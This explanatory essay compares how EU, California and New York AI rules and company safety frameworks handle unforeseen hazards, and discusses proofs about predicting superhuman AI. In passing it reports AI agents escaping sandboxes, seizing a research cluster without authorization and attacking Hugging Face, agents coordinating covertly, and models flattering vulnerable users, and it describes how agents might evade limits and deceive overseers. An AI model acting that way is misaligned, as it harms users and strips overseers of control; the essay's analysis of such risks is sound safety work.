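Companies and prosecutors can both read this list and know fairly well what a company has to cover. The law also covers some harms that nobody has described in detail, since a model could evade control in many ways. But it doesn't cover harm caused in any way not on the list, even if thousands of people die.

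Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A hundred separate cases

Suppose 100 million people use a chat assistant, and each year its replies contribute to the death or serious self-injury of one in a million of them, or 100 people. They live in different towns, and nothing connects their cases except the assistant.

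| | EU definition and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Covered: public mental health is one of the code's examples | Not covered: no listed act includes encouraging self-harm |
| Counting the cases | Together, as harm spread across many users | Separately, because each is its own incident |
| Link to capability | Disputed | Not reached, because the cases fail the other tests |
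| Duty before release | Consider the risk and describe the search to the AI Office | Probably none |
| Duty after a death | Report it within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement | Probably none |

The total of 100 is twice California's figure of 50, but each incident has only one victim. New York's law would probably treat the cases similarly. SB 53 is not California's only protection, because the state's companion chatbot law addresses this kind of harm. But that law covers a hazard legislators already knew about, and the next harm spread thinly across millions of people would need another law.

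In the EU, the argument would depend on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could point out that a much weaker chatbot can also agree with a desperate person. The Belgian man who died in 2023 had been talking to a chatbot on the Chai app, not to one of the leading models. A regulator could reply that an advanced model is more convincing, remembers more about its users and holds their attention for longer. It could add that the code lists the number of users as a source of systemic risk. The wording of the definition favours the developer, as does the drafters' own reading. So the open clause would probably make the developer consider the hazard, but might not make it do anything more.

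The reporting rule is likely to be more effective because it has no minimum number of victims. Under the code, a developer must report a death if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model directly or indirectly led to the death. The developer has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. If it learned of only one in five cases, the AI Office would still receive 20 reports a year, and could notice the pattern before anyone proved the cause. The developer would never hear of many cases, though, because a family may not know the person had been talking to a chatbot.

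### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or recall them were due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That left regulators four months to use them by early December 2026. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. It is easier to establish that a company broke its framework than that the framework should have covered something it left out.

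CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the EU code to meaningfully improve safety if developers adopt it widely. Developers don't have to adopt the code, since they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

An open clause also needs officials who can recognise what a developer has left out. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. They wanted a foresight unit for this and a safety unit of 100 people. OpenAI had created a similar gap when it stopped assigning a team to look for unknown risks.

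### The industry's case for a short list

The differences in wording reflect a dispute about what unknown risk should justify. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends short lists in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It argues that frameworks are most valuable for risks that AI makes worse than existing tools do, could cause severe, large-scale harm, have a credible pathway to that harm, and could take effect instantly or irreversibly.

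The Forum also considers other risks. Some developers look for them by studying how people use their models or consulting experts from unfamiliar fields, and the four tests can then help them decide whether a newly identified risk belongs in a framework. But the Forum warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" about pathways. This is sensible for a company with limited staff, which can't investigate every disaster someone might imagine.

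Requiring evidence of a credible pathway is hard to reconcile with the Frontier Model Forum's own observation that unknown risks typically lack adequate warning signs before they take full effect. If the Forum is right, a developer that waits for such evidence might not get it until the harm has occurred.

### Putting a number on what is missing

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) argues that developers should account for dangers nobody understands yet. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, but it presents only its writers' own views. It reviews five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025, except OpenAI's, for which it uses the 2023 version.

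They compared AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines she can detect and tries to get better at detecting them, but she also needs some way to avoid the ones she can't detect yet. They found that the companies handled known dangers best and had almost no protection against undetected ones. They welcomed OpenAI's 2023 promise to search for unknown risks, but objected that it offered no protection from a risk until someone had identified it.

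Collman and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the risk well enough. It also promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. They point out that Anthropic can't make that case for a risk it doesn't understand well enough. An estimate that the risk from persuasion was very low would be a good reason to leave it out, but a lack of understanding is not.

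They want each developer to publish the total risk it expects to impose on society, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger, and how much residual risk it will accept. Residual risk is what remains after all the safeguards. The total can be written as

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + u$$

where $r_i$ is the residual risk from each listed hazard and $u$ is the risk from everything not on the list. (The formula ignores overlaps, which matter little when the risks are small.) Suppose a developer will accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and its listed hazards add up to 0.2 per cent. It can go ahead if $u$ is below 0.8 per cent. If it never mentions $u$, it has in effect assumed that $u$ is zero.

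The obvious objection is that nobody can measure $u$. An expert who thinks it is 0.1 per cent would release the model and one who thinks it is 5 per cent would not, and no test could show who is right. A company could also choose whatever number let it continue, as with Mowshowitz's score for unknown unknowns. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the numbers, and think this is largely why they should be published. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

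NASA can base some of its estimates on tests of parts and on earlier flights. An AI developer has less to go on, but it does have a record of what its past assessments missed. If they had missed a serious hazard in three of its last ten releases, it could hardly claim that the chance of missing another was close to zero. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, and it gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A developer can use its record to estimate how often it misses hazards, but not how bad the next one will be.

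Stating an absolute limit would also help with a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each developer asks only how much risk its model adds to what is already on the market, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. For example, ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points bring the total to about 1 per cent.

### Christiano's defence of scaling policies

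Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, defended frameworks of this kind in October 2023 in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. "Responsible scaling policy" was an early name for a frontier safety framework. He believed that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk from AI by a factor of ten, but he did not think they made AI development safe. He preferred a global pause in principle, wanted regulation as well, and wrote that a company that caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction could hardly be called responsible.

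His estimate depends on the world probably seeing strong signs of danger before a catastrophe. If $d$ is the share of the risk that comes with a warning in time, and $m$ is the share of those warnings that people handle successfully, then the fraction of the risk that remains is

$$1 - d\,m$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $m = 1$, a tenth of the risk remains, which is Christiano's factor of ten. If people handle only half the warnings ($m = 0.5$), 55 per cent remains. If they handle every warning but only half the danger produces a warning ($d = 0.5$), 50 per cent remains.

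In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano said he worried more about $m$, because managing a danger seemed extremely difficult even after it appeared. Collman and colleagues worry about both, but on unlisted hazards they object that developers overestimate $d$. Another participant in that discussion thought the factor was closer to 1.25 than ten, mainly because the outcome might depend on how hard it is to align a model at all, which a pause of a few years might not change.

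Later events have given each side some support. OpenAI failed to act on a warning before the Hugging Face breach, since its staff already knew about the agents' message board. Researchers found emergent misalignment by luck, and a developer that relied on its listed tests would have had no warning of it. Neither was a catastrophe, so both are weak evidence about the warnings that would precede one.

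### Who has to prove what

Under a capability trigger, a developer can usually keep scaling until a test shows danger. Critics in the 2023 debate wanted scaling to stop until the developer had shown that it was safe. They argued that the possibility of a catastrophe from an unknown unknown was reason enough to stop, unless someone could show that a little more scaling would help safety.

One reply in the discussion under Christiano's post accepted that unknown unknowns are a valid basis for concern, but denied that anyone can shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted. People who want governments or companies to act have to persuade them, and saying only that something unknown might go wrong probably won't. The same reply argued that a written policy makes persuasion easier, because critics can attack a specific commitment more effectively than a vague promise to be careful.

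This is a good description of politics in 2023, but it doesn't settle who should carry the burden. Legislators can assign it by law. A drug company, for example, generally has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The EU has done something similar for part of the risk from AI. A developer that signs the code must justify to the AI Office why its model's systemic risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

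Every new technology comes with unknown risks, and if those alone were enough to stop a project, they would stop vaccines and bridges too. Critics therefore still need a reason to treat AI differently. Collman and colleagues' reason is that engineers know a bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, whereas nobody can set such a limit for the most advanced AI. Whether someone accepts a heavier burden of proof then depends mostly on whether they believe catastrophes of that size are possible. The argument gives less support for stopping development over a hazard like the hundred self-harm cases, though a regulator could still require a developer to look for such cases.

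### Safety cases need a complete list too

A safety case is one way to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has to argue that a model is safe enough to release, even if no test has set off a trigger. If the argument is inadequate, the developer does not release the model.

A safety case can miss the same risks as the list of thresholds that triggers it. If a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattack, the company has to argue that it has dealt with that danger, but it doesn't have to address hazards that have no level. Collman and colleagues add that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that has just crossed a known threshold may also have crossed an unknown one. Safeguards aimed at the known ability might do nothing about the other.

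A case for the whole system would need to establish two things:

1. The developer has controlled every hazard on its list.
2. The list contains every hazard that matters.

Better testing of the listed hazards strengthens only the first claim, that those hazards are controlled. Suppose the list has ten hazards, the developer is 99 per cent sure that it has controlled each one, and it is 90 per cent sure that the list is complete. If these judgements are independent, its confidence in both claims is $0.99^{10} \times 0.9$, or about 81 per cent. Raising its confidence in each control to 99.9 per cent brings the result to about 89 per cent, and further improvements to the controls can't bring it above 90 per cent.

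This is why Anthropic had to claim in its August 2026 risk report that its threat modelling was sufficient. A developer can't prove such a claim by testing, because every test is designed to detect something specific, or at least records only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought to include.

A hazard missed in one model can also be missed in the next. The EU code lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, but if nobody examined a hazard in the earlier model, comparing the two would not reveal it in the new one. A reference model must meet several conditions, one of which is satisfied if it was already on the market when the code appeared. GPT-4o, which tended to flatter users, met that condition.

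Testing a company's safety measures on hazards its designers were not told about gives some evidence of how complete the measures are. A participant in the 2023 debate suggested keeping some known problems secret for this purpose. If outsiders held back 20 hazards and the measures stopped 14, the company would have some reason to expect the measures to stop other unlisted hazards, and a clear warning that they would not stop all of them. The result would apply only to the kinds of hazard that outsiders can think of.

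Another approach is to limit what a model can do, for example with a sandbox, instead of listing what might go wrong. The developer then has to show that the sandbox has no way out. Listing every way out is probably easier than listing every hazard, but OpenAI did not have a complete list for the sandboxes its agents escaped before they attacked Hugging Face.

Staged release also requires less foresight, and the EU code gives it as an example of a safeguard. The developer starts with a few users and admits more if nothing goes wrong. If none of the first $n$ users suffers serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence, by a standard statistical rule. After a trial with 10,000 users and no serious harm, the true rate could still be three in 10,000, which would mean 240,000 people in a product with 800 million users.

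## Whether hazards from superhuman AI can be foreseen at all

A law can require a developer to search for unlisted hazards, but the search helps only if somebody can recognise a hazard when they find it. Some researchers doubt that anyone could do this for an AI system much more capable than people. They mean "unforeseen" in the strongest of its three senses, that nobody could have known about the hazard. Their argument starts from board games, where machines overtook people years ago.

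### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. If one player's rating is $D$ points above her opponent's, her expected score in a game is roughly

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

according to a handbook of FIDE, the international chess federation. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 800 points, the stronger player expects $1/(1+10^{-2})$, or 0.99, which could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games.

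The Elo formula fits real games fairly well. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* looked at 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points. The formula predicts that the favourite will score 90.9 per cent in such games, and the favourites scored 88.2 per cent. So a spectator who knows only the ratings can forecast the result of a mismatch without knowing how the stronger player will win.

Forecasting a superhuman AI's exact moves is much harder than forecasting what it will try to achieve. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, to explain why. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they built a better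 chess player than themselves, though they still knew that it would try to win.

Suppose an amateur chess player estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same expectations about each program's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the program has probably found something she missed. Safety testers can face the same problem with a capable model. For example, some ExploitGym agents ran experiments for their group that would have looked like incompetence to anyone who saw only each agent's own task.

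The best-known surprise of this kind is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, which Google Arts & Culture explains was the program's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose it. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Lee's win came with move 78, which had the same odds, so a person can surprise a strong machine too.

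Anyone watching AlphaGo play Lee Sedol could have listed move 37 beforehand as a possible move, because a Go board has only 361 points, but people failed to see that it was a good one. A hazard missing from a safety framework can be harder to find, because there is no complete list of what an AI could do in the world.

To forecast the result, the spectator also has to know that the stronger player wants to win, and her confidence in the ratings comes from a long record of games between people in the same pool. In a February 2026 list, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in a variant with shuffled starting positions. Nobody can subtract the best human rating from that number and apply the formula, because the two pools are separate. A new kind of AI acting in the world would have no record of earlier games.

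### Vinge's wall and the air conditioner

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*).

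Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a less sweeping conclusion in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines a friend driving him through a city to the airport. He can't predict the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a system becomes more capable, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where those actions will lead. Arbital's article rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

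Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the stronger claim that a system might know facts that people don't, and use them in ways that people wouldn't recognise as likely to work even if they saw the plan. Someone in the eleventh century could understand a scheme to cool a house by running river water over its walls, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Similarly, a safety team could read an AI system's whole plan and miss the danger because they didn't know the facts it relied on.

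A system doesn't have to be smarter than people overall to surprise them like this. It may only be searching possibilities that people find hard to explore. Conversely, a smarter system may be unable to surprise people in a very simple setting. Even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategy. But according to the article, the computer playing the game is part of the real world. If the program could use its circuits as a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have options outside the game.

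### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy set out to prove that people can't predict a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. His proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. No person is that smart, by definition, so the supposition is false.

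If the proof's steps are sound, she will fail to predict at least one decision, but not necessarily most of them. Correctly predicting 999 decisions out of 1,000 would be consistent with the proof, although the one she missed could be the one that mattered. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make better-than-chance statistical forecasts, and that they can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the individual steps it will take.

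The third step holds only for a person without help. A beginner who runs her own copy of a chess program, with the same settings and hardware, can predict all its moves, but she plays well only while she has the copy.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make it safer. That conclusion depends on another premise, that some of the options available to the AI are dangerous. Spectators can't predict a chess program's next move, but they are safe because no legal move can hurt them. However, designers may be wrong about which options a system has, as in the example of the noughts and crosses program with a radio.

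### Harm and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The halting problem is to say whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to harm as follows:

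1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If $T$ stops, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if $T$ stops, and causes none if $T$ runs for ever.
4. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could examine HaltHarm and so work out whether $T$ stops. Since no procedure can do that for every $T$, no procedure can always recognise harmful programs.

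Goldbach's conjecture can illustrate the construction. Proposed in 1742, it states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine could check the even numbers one by one and release a poison if it found an exception. To know whether the machine would ever hurt anyone, an inspector would have to prove or disprove the conjecture, which mathematicians have not managed to do in almost three centuries.

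Any sensible inspector would still reject the machine, because it has a tank of poison attached. The theorem rules out a check that is right about every program, but it allows a cautious check that rejects any program it can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones. It also allows proofs about a particular program, or about a restricted class of programs built to be easy to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this answer and don't think it helps. Engineers already verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but a superintelligence that worked on epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. A cautious check might reject every system worth building. The harmful step in the proof also has a label, HarmHumans, which a real system's harmful steps would lack.

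### What people have managed to prove

Alfonseca and colleagues used very small programs to illustrate the difficulty. Their example was the set of Turing machines (simple idealised computers) with five internal states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. In 2016, people believed that about 40 of these machines would run for ever, but nobody had proved it. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove which of the machines that stop runs longest.

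*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-checked proof, produced by volunteers, that establishes whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Methods that each handle a large family of machines settled most cases, and 13 machines needed proofs of their own. No general procedure can decide for every possible machine whether it stops, but the volunteers didn't need one to settle all of these cases.

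The success may not extend to larger machines. Predicting what some six-state Turing machines will do already looks like a hard problem in mathematics. With 748 states, one can build a machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle, provided those axioms are consistent. A frontier model is vastly larger, but size alone doesn't determine how hard a program is to verify. A large program designed to be checked can be easier to verify than a tiny one that nobody designed.

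Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can test an arbitrary model for alignment, and propose building models only from parts and operations that engineers have proved safe. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could check its answer to every possible input. But for messages of just 100 characters, at eight bits each, there would be $2^{800}$ inputs, a number with 241 digits. They therefore suggest having a second program, which they call a judge, check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one.

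The filter provably blocks everything the judge rejects, but people have to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. The guarantee doesn't help with unlisted hazards, because a judge written by people who had never thought of a hazard would let it through. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. When a model runs in a loop as an agent, a series of approved outputs can add up to something the judge would have rejected. Melo and colleagues want such systems to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes it possible to check them but doesn't ensure that they are safe.

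Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof that a system is safe may not hold after the system changes. If a system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine from its present safety whether the next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep a safety certificate automatically. This is a fair warning about self-improving AI, but the result again concerns procedures that must work for every system. Gumbau Mezquita allows that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment. A developer could therefore forbid changes between checks, though this would make the system less general.

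These theorems have little bearing on current frameworks, because developers don't claim to have proved their models safe. The more serious challenge is that people have repeatedly failed to imagine what later knowledge would make possible.

### Foreseeing a harm without its means

A chess player who can't foresee how Stockfish will beat her still knows that the game will end in checkmate. Developers could likewise list the outcomes they want to prevent, such as mass deaths or a system that nobody can switch off, and guard against each one whatever its cause. Yampolskiy cites physics research by Israeli and Goldenfeld, which found that some processes that nobody can predict in detail are predictable on a larger scale.

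Chess, however, has one way to lose, which the rules state, whereas nobody has a complete list of what people would mind losing. Everyone would include mass death, but they might not think of radiologists losing their skill at reading scans. A tester who knows that a plan could end in many deaths still doesn't know what to look for when the model is ready for release. Classifying hazards by outcome is therefore most useful for the few outcomes that are both extreme and obvious.

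People may also be able to predict some of the steps, because many different goals favour the same subgoals, an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do better with more energy, money and computing power, and it can't do anything once someone has switched it off. People can therefore reason about a machine without knowing its purpose. In Arbital's example, an engineer who finds superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could infer that they carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Developers can look for such subgoals in advance, roughly as OpenAI does with its research category for autonomous replication.

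Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same subgoals. The evidence so far does not support so strong a claim. Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker, for example, showed no sign of trying to preserve itself. The argument also assumes a system that consistently pursues some goal over time. ChatGPT's flattery harmed people even though the model wasn't pursuing a goal in this way, and a tester who watched only for models gathering power would have missed it.

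Physics limits what any system can do, and Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using its laws to exclude some possibilities. No amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Some limits apply to prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, to about the size of the disk, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce.

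A superhuman AI might not have to predict events far ahead, because it could adjust as they unfold, as a player can watch a ball and respond after each bounce. The limits set by physics are also very loose. They permit engineered pandemics and the collapse of a country's power supply, so a list of everything they allow would be useless as a list of triggers. People have also been wrong about these limits before, and those who claim that the hazards can't be foreseen at all ask why this generation should be the first to know all the true laws.

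Resource limits are tighter, and people can set some of them. A system with one computer and no money can do less than the same system with a data centre, whatever it knows. But OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a research cluster without authorization, so a resource limit lasts only as long as the system can't get more.

The last reply is that safety teams could use AI to find hazards they would miss themselves, just as the beginner could predict every move with a copy of the chess program. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that there are mathematical limits to how far one AI can guarantee that another is safe. Gumbau Mezquita adds that any supervisor able to audit a general system would be as hard to verify as the system itself, and so would the supervisor's supervisor.

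Most safety teams don't need a guarantee, though. In the article's air conditioner example, the eleventh-century householder sees only a sketch, and nobody runs the machine or explains it to him. If someone switched it on, he would feel the cold air at once, and with a patient explanation he might follow the physics. A developer can run a system in a restricted setting and have other models explain its plans. This is an advantage over the householder, but some plans do their damage the first time anyone runs them, and the quality of an explanation depends on the honesty and insight of the model that gives it. AI auditors such as Petri also still depend heavily on people's hints about what to look for.

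### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the premise

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of superhuman AI. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, transformative but still under human control. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People have always gained power by using tools, and they can use AI the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

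If they are right, Yampolskiy's proof fails at its definition, because no system would be smarter than every person once people can use AI themselves. Chess would also be a misleading model for other tasks, since people lose to chess programs mainly because they can't calculate enough. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability from limits of knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task. Faster calculation might do little to improve the forecast of an election that depends on chance, or to speed up the development of a drug that needs years of trials.

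The essay tests this view by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, AI changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. The experiments don't settle the question, because the debaters had no AI to help them and giving part of a small bonus to charity is a mild case of acting against one's interests.

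AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, one of which it summarises as the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Chess gives the critics some support on this point. A person with a chess program easily beats a person without one, but against a top program she now does best by copying her own program's moves. She plays as well as her program but contributes almost nothing to the decisions. If the same happened in other work, people with AI would be as capable as the AI only while it did what they wanted.

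Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about where to look for danger now. ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's image editing and emergent misalignment all surprised people or did harm without superhuman general intelligence. Their emphasis on power is also practical, because developers can decide what a system may control, even though they can't easily measure how its intelligence compares with a person's. The dispute over whether new abilities appear suddenly matters less for that decision, since developers can restrict a system's access before a particular ability appears.

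### Lists of capabilities and limits on outcomes

A list of capabilities describes means, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. Vinge's argument is strongest against such lists, because we can't predict which means a more capable system would choose. Someone playing Stockfish can't list the moves that will beat her, but she can expect to lose and decide how much to bet on that basis.

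Suppose a company lets an AI agent do its purchasing. A developer working from a list of capabilities would test the agent for skill at fraud and hacking. If the company limited outcomes instead, its bank would refuse to pay out more than £10,000 a day from the agent's account, and no contract would be valid until a person signed it. Even if the agent found a trick that nobody had imagined, the account could lose only £10,000 a day.

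Setting the limit also takes some foresight. The limit protects the company's account but not its reputation, which the agent could damage without spending anything, and it has to account for losses across companies. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and it fails at all of them on the same day, they lose £10 million between them, even though each stayed within its limit. The manager also has to sign contracts without fully understanding them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes this as normal for anyone who builds a more capable successor, because the builder must approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do.

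Most importantly, a limit works only while the system can't get round it. An agent that could find unknown flaws in the bank's software could raise its own allowance, and a persuasive enough agent could get the manager to raise it. Developers would therefore still need capability thresholds, mainly for the abilities that defeat limits: hacking, manipulation, deceiving overseers and acquiring resources. To test for these abilities, developers would need to foresee how a system might escape its limits, but not what it would do afterwards. The list of abilities would be short but could still be incomplete, as the radio in the noughts and crosses machine suggests.
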